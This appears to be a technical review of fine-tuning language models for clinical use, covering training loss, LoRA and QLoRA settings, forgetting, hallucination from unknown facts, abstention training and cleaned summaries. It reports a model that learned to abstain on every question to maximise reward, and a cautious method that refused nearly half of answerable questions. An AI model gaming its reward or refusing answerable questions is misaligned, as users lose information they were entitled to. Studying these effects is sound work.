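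Each model family has its own markers. If the tuning software uses the wrong ones, training still runs, but the model has to learn an unfamiliar layout along with the task. Long examples can cause another error that doesn't stop training. The software cuts off text beyond a set length, and if this removes part of the record but leaves the full answer, the model trains on statements whose source it never received.

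### What the training loss measures

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, write the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt (the instruction and input in their template), and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference answer. P is the probability the model assigns to each answer token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole answer given the prompt. Most recipes leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write the answer but not to reproduce the record.

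A reference token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each small batch of examples, the software calculates how a slight change in each trainable parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. Reference tokens that the model gave a low probability have the most influence on these adjustments.

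A patient's record might list metformin without a dose, while the doctor's summary, which serves as the reference, says "metformin 500 mg twice daily". Before tuning, the model might give "500" a probability of only 0.05 because the record doesn't support it. That token then adds 3.0 to the loss. If tuning raises its probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. The loss falls because the model has become more likely to write a dose that isn't in the record.

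If the summary had contained "metformin, dose not recorded", the same formula would have pushed the model toward a faithful statement. The record enters the formula only as part of x, and no term compares the answer with the record or with medical knowledge. A reference answer that gave a maximum dose of 5,000 mg for metformin would therefore train the model to repeat that error.

Like ROUGE, the loss penalizes correct paraphrases and gives a dose no more weight than a linking word with the same predicted probability. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, uses a different loss.

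Models can also get much better at predicting medical text without learning more medicine. *MedLLM* (2026) reports this for its model, which has fewer than a billion parameters and was trained further on medical text with the same kind of token-by-token loss. Over 1.26 billion tokens, the model's perplexity roughly halved, but its average accuracy on medical benchmarks stayed at 30%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values mean better prediction. A larger model might learn more facts from the same text, but a falling loss alone would not prove it.

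### LoRA and QLoRA

Full tuning changes every parameter and needs far more memory than running the model. For each parameter, the software usually stores four numbers: the parameter's value, its gradient and two running averages. Each number takes four bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 GB, plus memory for the text it is processing.

LoRA reduces this by freezing the original weights and training small matrices beside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses:

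W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. The shared dimension, 16, is called the rank. B and A together have 131,072 weights, which is 0.8% of W's 16.8 million. Their product, BA, can be added to W because it has the same shape, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. The software multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor before adding it. B usually starts at zero, so training begins with the original model.

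The share of parameters that are trained depends on the rank, the size of the matrices and how many of them receive additions. It was about 0.36% across the six open models in *DocTalk* (2026), a study of medical question answering, and 0.16% for the 9-billion-parameter model in *OncoTriad-QA* (2026), a cancer benchmark. Training the *OncoTriad-QA* model took about 24 hours on two data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

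QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. This shrinks the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to about 4 GB, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 35 GB. The software converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation and trains B and A in higher precision throughout. Zhou and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B with QLoRA and a close variant on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Vahdati and colleagues cite a team that used QLoRA to train Llama3-70B on 6.5 million radiology reports.

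Rounding the weights to 4 bits introduces small errors. Fatehi and colleagues used the 4-bit version only for training, then combined the trained matrices with the 16-bit model to write notes. Neither LoRA nor QLoRA changes the loss, so both still train the model to imitate the training answers, including any invented facts.

### Settings that matter

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Recent LoRA recipes mostly use 0.0001 or 0.0002, but the best value depends partly on how many parameters the tuning changes. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which tunes a 24-billion-parameter model, therefore searches between 0.00001 and 0.0004 separately for each set-up. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine proposed improvements on general tasks such as mathematics and coding. Once each method had a suitable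 learning rate, the methods' best results were within 1 to 2% of each other. A hospital would probably gain more from trying several learning rates than from choosing a newer LoRA variant.

An epoch is one pass through the training examples. Tran and Dang trained for one epoch, Fatehi and colleagues for three, and *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used 15. Too many epochs can make a model memorize the training answers, so developers often save several versions and keep the one with the lowest loss on examples held out of training, as Fatehi and colleagues did. That version best predicts the reference answers, but it may not hallucinate the least.

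#### How many examples?

Nazar recommends at least a few thousand or tens of thousands of examples and says that nobody knows the ideal number for a model of a given size. Much smaller sets can change how a model writes. Lyu and colleagues tuned a model to write the conclusion of a chest X-ray report from its findings, and scored its output by averaging six measures of similarity to the reference. The score rose from 0.20 without tuning to 0.48 with eight examples, 0.53 with 512 and 0.65 with the full training set. Eight examples produced about 60% of the total gain but are too few to teach a model radiology, so most of that early gain must come from format and phrasing.

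Adding more data of the wrong kind can also lower a model's performance. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*, trained Llama 2 on a mixture of tasks. When they increased one source of medical questions and answers from 50,000 to 200,000 examples, the model's scores for finding the names of diseases, drugs and genes in text fell on all five tests, by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

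#### Which starting model?

A developer can start from a base model or from one that already follows instructions. Lyu and colleagues tested both. They made their clinical base model by further pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on medical literature and hospital notes. It scored 22% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions such as length limits, while Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 53%.

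After tuning on each of five clinical writing tasks, the clinical and general models scored within 0.01 of each other. Lyu and colleagues got the best results from a merged model, made by blending the two models' weights before tuning. It scored 0.295 on summaries of hospital stays, against 0.264 for the clinical base model. These scores all measure similarity, so they don't show which starting model leads to fewer invented facts.

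#### Loss of earlier skills

Tuning on medical answers can damage skills the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,704 medical questions and answers. The model's accuracy on new medical questions rose from 35.3% to 44.8%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, fell from 91.8% to 36.4%, which would make it a worse choice for a hospital that needs a model to add up doses.

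The wording of the training answers caused much of this damage. When Karan and colleagues had the model rewrite the expert answers in its own words, then trained it on those versions, medical accuracy reached 45.7% and its GSM8K score fell only to 82.1%. However, the model can introduce new errors when rewriting, so each new answer would need to be checked against the original.

Diao and colleagues trace forgetting to tokens where the model is confident of one continuation and the reference text has another. After ordinary medical tuning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 72.6 to 73.6 on medical tests but fell from 85.0 to 75.3 on IFEval. Their remedy gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident. It kept the medical gain and limited the IFEval loss to about three points. But as they acknowledge, it can also preserve the model's confident errors, which tuning against hallucination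 most needs to correct.

A simpler remedy is a smaller learning rate, which *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* recommends because it preserved more general ability at similar performance on the new task. Developers can also mix general examples with the medical ones, though the proportions they use vary widely. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) used 17% medical data and 83% general. Aloe, a medical model reviewed in Alqahtani’s *Refining medical large language models* (2025), used eight medical examples for every general one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forget less during instruction tuning, which puts hospitals that can only run small ones at a disadvantage.

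A model that loses the ability to follow instructions may hallucinate more, because hospitals rely on prompts such as "use only the record" to prevent it. Training can override a prompt, as it did in the model that Fatehi and colleagues tuned. The prompt asked for full section headings, such as "Subjective", but the training notes used single letters, and the tuned model used the letters in all 250 test notes. An instruction to leave out unrecorded doses might fail in the same way if the training notes contain such doses, though the experiment didn't test that.

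### Early medical models

The first instruction-tuned medical models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, ChatDoctor tuned Meta's Llama on more than 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors, and MedAlpaca assembled a training collection of more than 160,000 entries. For AlpaCare, also in 2023, experts wrote 167 seed examples and GPT-4 expanded them into 52,000. Rohanian and colleagues trained Llama2-MedTuned on about 200,000 examples, roughly half of them questions and answers and the rest mostly tasks such as finding disease names. Its larger version judged whether one medical sentence follows from another with 89% accuracy, against 37% for Llama 2 before tuning. On most of the other tasks, the untuned model's output was too irregular to score, so a large part of what tuning achieved was teaching the model to answer in the required format.

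### Two recipes from 2026

Tran and Dang tuned a model to answer medical questions, and Fatehi and colleagues tuned one to write notes from conversations. Their settings are typical of current practice with small models:

| Setting | Tran and Dang | Fatehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering exam questions | Writing a visit note from a conversation |
| Starting model | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-3-4B-IT |
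| Training examples | 168,574 | 9,250 |
| Method | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Examples per update | 16 | 32 |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

Tran and Dang collected 194,000 questions from three public sets. About 94% came from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, and the rest from US licensing-style questions and PubMedQA. After removing duplicates, they kept 168,574 examples for training and 3,440 for testing. They trained the model to write the explanation of each answer, because training on the letter of the correct option would teach it to guess letters.

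They added LoRA matrices to all seven weight matrices in every layer, giving 10.1 million trainable parameters, or 1.7% of the model. The learning rate rose during the first 3% of training and then declined gradually to zero. The trained matrices fit in a 40 MB file. They used two ordinary graphics cards, one with 8 GB of memory and the other with 12 GB. At the 4.6 seconds per update measured on the smaller card, the 10,536 updates would take about 13 hours, excluding the tests run during training.

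Tran and Dang mainly wanted to find bugs in training software, so they ran the same recipe in PyTorch, the standard software, and in their own framework. The most damaging bug was a wrong chat template. Qwen3's template begins each reply with an empty block reserved for reasoning, but the first version of the training text used a generic layout. Every training measure had looked normal before the template was corrected, yet the correction lowered the loss on held-out examples by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of fixing two arithmetic errors.

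With the correct template, held-out loss fell from 3.67 before training to 2.16 at the end. Tran and Dang report a 31% drop in perplexity, from 12.57 to 8.70, but their starting figure is from the first test, after 250 updates. The untrained model's perplexity was about 39. Three quarters of the total fall in loss came in those first 250 updates, which covered only 4,000 examples. Such a rapid improvement probably came more from learning how exam explanations are written than from learning medicine.

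Tran and Dang did not test the model's accuracy or safety, and they do not claim that it answers questions correctly. They warn that exam material is not clinical practice and that a model can get better at predicting clinical text while remaining unsafe.

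## Why can instruction tuning make hallucination worse?

Instruction tuning can make a model hallucinate more when the training answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. This mainly affects models that answer medical questions from memory, because they have no record to copy from.

Suppose a training example asks for the dose of a drug for a rare disease and gives the correct answer. Tuning pushes the model toward that dose whether or not the drug appeared in pretraining. If the model saw the drug often in pretraining, it only has to learn to recall the dose. If it never saw the drug, it can lower the loss by memorizing the dose, which takes many repetitions, or by becoming more likely to state a typical-sounding dose for any unfamiliar drug. This second change makes the training answers slightly more probable, but it also leads the model to invent doses for drugs that the training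 set doesn't cover.

### An experiment with known and unknown facts

Researchers had suspected this effect since at least 2021. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiment that most later work builds on. The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

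First they had to find out what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

| Category | Answers before tuning | Share of facts |
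|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer correct with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never correct, but some sampled answers correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%, and tuned the model on each for up to 50 epochs. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The model answered every question, so lower accuracy meant more false answers.

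The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned more of the unknown examples. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

A straight-line formula fits the results from all the training sets well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

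accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning unknown examples that amount to a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, but by less than half as much.

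The model lost facts it had previously known. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions, compared with 98.4% for a model trained for as long on highly known facts.

Stopping training when accuracy peaked avoided most of the damage. At that point, the model had barely learned the unknown examples, so removing them from the training set made almost no difference. With them removed, accuracy stayed close to its peak even when training continued for all 50 epochs. Training only on highly known examples gave a lower peak accuracy (40.5%) than training on maybe-known ones (43.6%), apparently because the model needed practice at recalling facts it knew less well.

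Filtering like this takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort their facts, and the sorting applies to only one model. Filtering also doesn't prevent all forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned the open-weight model Qwen2-7B only on facts classed as "maybe known". About a fifth of the facts it had known best dropped by at least one category, although some of these drops were chance differences between rounds of testing.

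### More accurate training text, less accurate model

The experiment used answers of a few words, but the same problem can occur in longer text. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran a pilot study in which Llama 2 7B wrote short biographies. When the untuned model could draw on retrieved passages, its biographies were much more accurate. Lin and colleagues used these better biographies of 500 people as training answers, expecting the tuned model to become more accurate too. For comparison, they tuned another copy on biographies that the model had written from memory. They tested all versions on 183 other people:

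| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Untuned, with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| Preference tuning, both answers from memory | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| Preference tuning, retrieval answer preferred to memory answer | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

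SFT on the more accurate biographies produced the less accurate model, by 2.2 points. That gap is small for a test on 183 people, but preference tuning made it much larger. When the preferred biography came from retrieval and the rejected one from memory, wrong claims rose to 34.9 per biography and correct ones fell. The biographies also became longer, which may explain part of the increase in wrong claims. FactTune, in which both biographies come from memory and the preferred one has the higher FActScore, made the model slightly more accurate than it was before tuning.

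Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved passages contained facts the model didn't know, and training on them taught it to write about unfamiliar things. They therefore used the untuned model's own answers as training data for factual questions and kept human answers for other requests. Together with a preference-tuning stage that also rewarded accuracy, this raised Llama 2 70B's FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training.

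The SFT part of this remedy may not be enough alone. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen 3 4B, a newer open-weight model, which then had a FActScore of 33.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 after ordinary SFT. A model's own answers leave out facts it has never learned, but they include its hallucinations, which the tuning then reinforces.

### When a whole kind of fact is new

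Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people so that they could control exactly what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, the facts about 2,000 of them. They then tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000.

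When all the training facts were known, the model gave the right birth year for 54.9% of the people in the test. This fell to 25.2% when the only change was that the birth years in training came from people it had never encountered. Accuracy on each of the other three kinds of fact fell similarly when that kind was unknown, but accuracy on the kinds that were still known fell by at most about 3 points. A few unknown facts did more harm when they were the only training examples of their kind than when they were mixed with known facts of the same kind.

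This damage appeared after three epochs, a normal length of training. When a whole kind of fact is new, early stopping may therefore offer less protection than Gekhman and colleagues found. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern with real facts from Wikidata, which is some evidence against the explanation that small models with recently taught facts are unusually fragile.

They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. A penalty that kept the attention layers close to their original behavior reduced the errors, which suggests the shift helps cause them.

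The harm also spread to other questions with similar wording. After the model learned new facts through one kind of reasoning question, its accuracy fell by 18.8% on questions with the same meaning and similar wording, and by 16.6% on questions that looked similar but asked something else. Accuracy fell by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording.

Changing the order of the training data can undo much of this harm. In one test by Dang and colleagues, the model already knew only a fifth of the facts in the training set. Training on those facts last brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the known and unknown facts together worked less well.

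### Forgetting and guessing

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the original experiment on open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on these test facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

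Kaplan and colleagues dispute the idea that the models mainly learn a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries up to a million invented places belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by at most 4 points with codes. If the cause were a general habit of answering, the codes should have done as much harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

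Their evidence for interference is strong, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing as a cause. They count a hallucination only when a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, so the count wouldn't change if the model started inventing answers to questions it could never answer.

Becker and colleagues did measure guessing. They split the training answers into claims and tested which ones the untuned Qwen 3 4B could recall. They then built three training sets in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims were known. All three had the same questions and the same 302 refusals among 2,079 examples. Each tuned model then had to write biographies of 500 people:

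| Known share of the training claims | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

When the training answers contained unknown claims, the model almost stopped declining to answer, even though it had seen the same number of refusals in training. This fits the idea that unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all were known and 12.6 when none were, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of unknown claims. The benefit appeared only in the fully known set, whereas the first experiment showed a linear trend. This suggests that partially filtering long answers could achieve little.

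Tuning on unknown facts thus seems to cause both forgetting and guessing, and the two need different remedies. LoRA only slightly reduces forgetting. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the best LoRA setting left accuracy on known facts at 83%, against 78% with full tuning. They did much better with self-distillation, which adds a term to the loss:

L = L(SFT) + λ × D

D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy saved after one epoch of training on known facts, and λ sets its weight. With this term, accuracy on known facts ended at 91%, and the model learned about as many new facts as without it. Training only the attention layers also preserved the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. That could suit a hospital that wants to teach the model a format but not new facts.

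Both methods also helped, though less, when Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 general instructions. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.1% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. The test had only 229 questions, so the drop under SFT is about six answers.

### What carries over to medicine

None of these studies tested medical facts, but there are reasons to expect similar problems with them. The facts that hospitals most want to add, such as doses of rare drugs and recommendations from new guidelines, are often the ones a small model lacks. If a guideline was published after pretraining, a whole kind of fact could also be new to the model, which was the most harmful case in Dang and colleagues' study.

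Drug names resemble one another, as the invented place names resembled real ones. Sitagliptin and linagliptin, for instance, share an ending because they belong to the same class of diabetes drugs. If interference works the same way here, teaching a model about a new drug in that class could damage its knowledge of the older ones. Questions about doses also tend to have similar wording, which would help the errors spread.

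Models may be most likely to lose facts that they know only partly. In the two larger models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts, compared with 11 to 12 points on facts the models knew well. A small model probably has only partial knowledge of less common drugs.

Medicine also differs from these experiments in a way that could reduce the harm. The researchers chose facts that a model can't infer from other facts, such as the country a town is in. A drug's side effects or dose often follow partly from its class, so a new medical fact may fit with what the model has already learned. But new guidelines sometimes reverse old advice, and the experiments didn't separately examine training that contradicts what the model has learned. Retrieval avoids the problem by giving the model the guideline when someone asks a question, instead of training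 the model on it.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a training answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, developers can replace the answer instead of deleting the example. R-Tuning, a method from Zhang and colleagues (2024), does this by finding the questions that the untuned model gets wrong and changing their training answers to "I don't know". A study by Kang and colleagues (2024) helps explain why this could work. As Gekhman and colleagues summarize it, a tuned model responds to an unfamiliar question by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A model trained to answer such questions with confidently stated doses will therefore do the same with new ones, while a model trained to abstain should abstain.

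Gekhman and colleagues tried this relabeling on the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and no longer fell with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so its correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested abstention (answering "I don't know") on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned a fixed reward r, whose value they varied.

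The reward for abstaining, r, determines how confident a model should be before it answers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering. Abstaining scores higher when p is below (1 + r)/2. At r = 0.3, the model should answer only if it is at least 65% likely to be right. At r = −0.5, abstaining scores no better than a random guess among four options does on average, and neither of the two trained models ever abstained at that setting.

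The results for Qwen-3-4B were:

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Untuned, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with r = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained with r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers fell by nearly as much. Compared with only offering the option, training with r = 0 lowered right answers by about 10 points and barely changed wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

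A weaker model can learn to abstain on every question. Granite-3.3-2B got fewer than half of the questions right before training, so at r = 0.3 it could get more reward by never answering, and it ended up saying "I don't know" every time. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite with R-Tuning before reinforcement learning. Because the model had been wrong so often, about 60% of its answers after R-Tuning were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, it abstained on 8% of questions and got 45% wrong, nearly the same as the untuned model when given the option to say "I don't know".

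Without such training, accurate models often fail to abstain when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave open and closed models medical exam questions, some with key details removed and some with an added option to abstain. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A doctor would react mainly to the missing details, so these models' abstentions do not reliably show whether a question can be answered.

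### The cost in refused questions

Becker and colleagues show that a cautious model can withhold a lot of useful information. In their best method, a stronger model edited the training answers to remove every claim that the untuned model couldn't recall reliably, and replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained. On biographies, Qwen 3 4B's unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 with ordinary SFT to about 2,000. But its supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and it declined to write biographies of 252 of the 500 people, up from 4.

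The FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this overstates the improvement because Becker and colleagues count each refusal as fully supported. Half of the biographies were refusals, so they scored 100% despite containing no facts. Min and colleagues excluded refusals when they introduced the score.

On biographies, the model trained with the cautious method mostly refused questions about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. Its refusals were much less selective on another test, which mixed real questions with questions about things that don't exist. The model trained with ordinary SFT refused 51% of the unanswerable questions and about 24% of the answerable ones. The cautious method raised these shares to 79% and 47%. At that rate, a model used in a hospital would refuse almost half of the questions that have an answer.

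### Uncertainty about the patient

A model can also be uncertain because the patient's record lacks the evidence for a diagnosis, even if the model has learned the relevant medicine. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models to recognize this. They compared the evidence in hospital notes from MIMIC-IV with published diagnostic criteria. In half of the notes, they hid enough evidence that the criteria were no longer met. They then tuned four open-weight models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 notes to give a diagnosis, indicate whether it was uncertain, and explain why.

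Before tuning, the models explained the uncertainty with an average accuracy of 0.017 out of 1. Afterward, they scored between 0.214 and 0.245. Tuning also raised accuracy on diseases absent from the training set, to between 0.142 and 0.187, and on notes from a second hospital system, to an average of 0.162. In a test on 200 cases, doctors who used one of the tuned models, called ConfiDx, did 26% better at explaining uncertainty than they did alone.

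A hospital could reuse these training answers when it changes models, because diagnostic criteria are the same for every model, whereas "I don't know" labels depend on which questions a particular model can answer. But even after tuning, more than three quarters of the explanations were wrong or incomplete by the study's measure, and the missing evidence was artificial. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the tuning reduced hallucination and leave that to future work.

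## Does cleaning the training text reduce hallucination?

Models that write from a patient's record are usually trained to produce documents that doctors wrote, which often contain statements the record doesn't support. Models tuned on text with these statements removed seem to hallucinate less than models tuned on the original text. It is much less clear whether they hallucinate less than models with no tuning.

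### What doctors add

A doctor writing discharge instructions knows things that aren't in the records the model receives. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries*, point out that some of these facts may never have been documented, while others may reflect changes made just before the patient left. Such statements are usually correct, but training on them still teaches the model to write similar details for patients whose records don't support them.

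Of the 286 statements that Hegselmann and colleagues marked in 100 doctor-written summaries, 15 contradicted the source and the rest added information that was not in it. The largest groups were single words such as "mild" (76), medical conditions (52), times (35) and medications (34). *Reverse Probing* (2026) reports that the marked passages make up 7.33% of the tokens in these summaries, compared with 2.05% in the model-written ones.

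Many facts in doctors' discharge summaries still lack support when checked against more than the hospital-course section. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' summaries for 200 hospital stays with nine categories of notes from the same stays. An LLM judge found support for only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the doctors' summaries, compared with 65.4% of the facts in summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from the same notes.

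The judge strictly required a single passage to support every detail of a fact, so anything a doctor had pieced together from two notes could fail. Much of a discharge summary also concerns the future, such as follow-up visits and medication changes, which earlier notes may not mention. The facts outside the 18.8% were therefore not necessarily wrong, but the figure does show how much of the doctors' text a model can't learn to write from the notes alone.

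Notes on doctor-patient conversations have the same problem to a smaller degree. In *FactsR* (2025), clinicians' notes had a groundedness score of 0.922 against the transcript, the lowest in the comparison. The effect on a model is clearest in radiology. Radiologists write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam" because they can see the earlier images. A model trained on these reports without the earlier images also learns to write comparisons, as *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes, and may then compare a patient's X-ray with one that doesn't exist.

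### An experiment with 100 cleaned summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned their 100 doctor-written summaries by hand. They replaced each marked statement with a useful fact from the source if there was one, and otherwise deleted it. They then used LoRA to tune one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They trained each copy for at most 16 passes through its training examples.

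Both copies wrote summaries for the same 20 new records. So did GPT-4, with five original examples in its prompt, five cleaned examples, or none. The two medical students marked the hallucinations without knowing which model had written which summary. The averages per summary were:

| Version | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, tuned on 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
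| Llama 2 70B, tuned on 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Llama 2 produced 40% fewer hallucinations after training on cleaned text. The length of its output and the number of missing key facts barely changed, so the reduction did not come from writing less.

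The total number of hallucinations fell from 52 to 31. Invented conditions fell from 16 to 7 and invented medications from 9 to 1, which together account for 17 of the 21 fewer hallucinations. Unsupported single words hardly changed, from 11 to 10, and contradictions rose from 3 to 4. This pattern is useful if it holds up, because an invented drug is usually more dangerous than an unsupported word such as "mild".

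Given the same made-up record, the model tuned on original summaries advised raising the metformin dose to 1,000 mg, which the record did not support. The model tuned on cleaned summaries told the patient to continue taking medications as before admission. Both models wrongly told the patient to keep taking antibiotics at home.

Jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary, which Hegselmann and colleagues don't consider a substantial change. The replacement facts may have caused the increase, because they came from a section that doctors write for other doctors. The added jargon would be a real drawback in a leaflet that patients are supposed to understand.

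### How certain is the reduction?

Twenty records is a small test. The number of hallucinations varied a lot between summaries, with a standard deviation of 2.39 for the model tuned on original text and 1.99 for the one tuned on cleaned text. If we treat the two sets of summaries as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2.39²/20 + 1.99²/20) ≈ 0.70

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is then 1.05 ± 2.03 × 0.70, or about −0.4 to 2.5 hallucinations per summary. The result is compatible with a very large reduction, no reduction, or a slight increase.

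That interval is probably too wide, because both models summarized the same 20 records. Some records invite more invention than others, and a paired analysis removes this variation by subtracting one model's count from the other's for each record. The standard deviation of these differences depends on r, the correlation between the two models' counts:

√(2.39² + 1.99² − 2 × r × 2.39 × 1.99)

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the differences | 95% interval for the reduction |
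|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | −0.4 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 to 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.9 |

The reduction would be statistically significant if r were above about 0.5. Calculating r requires the count for each record, not just the averages and standard deviations. Hegselmann and colleagues released the labels needed for these counts in 2025, together with the source text of every summary, so any researcher with access to the database could match the pairs and calculate r.

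Even a narrow interval would reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of records. The experiment used one tuned model for each kind of training text, and tuning again with the examples in a different order could give somewhat different counts.

### Cleaned text or no tuning?

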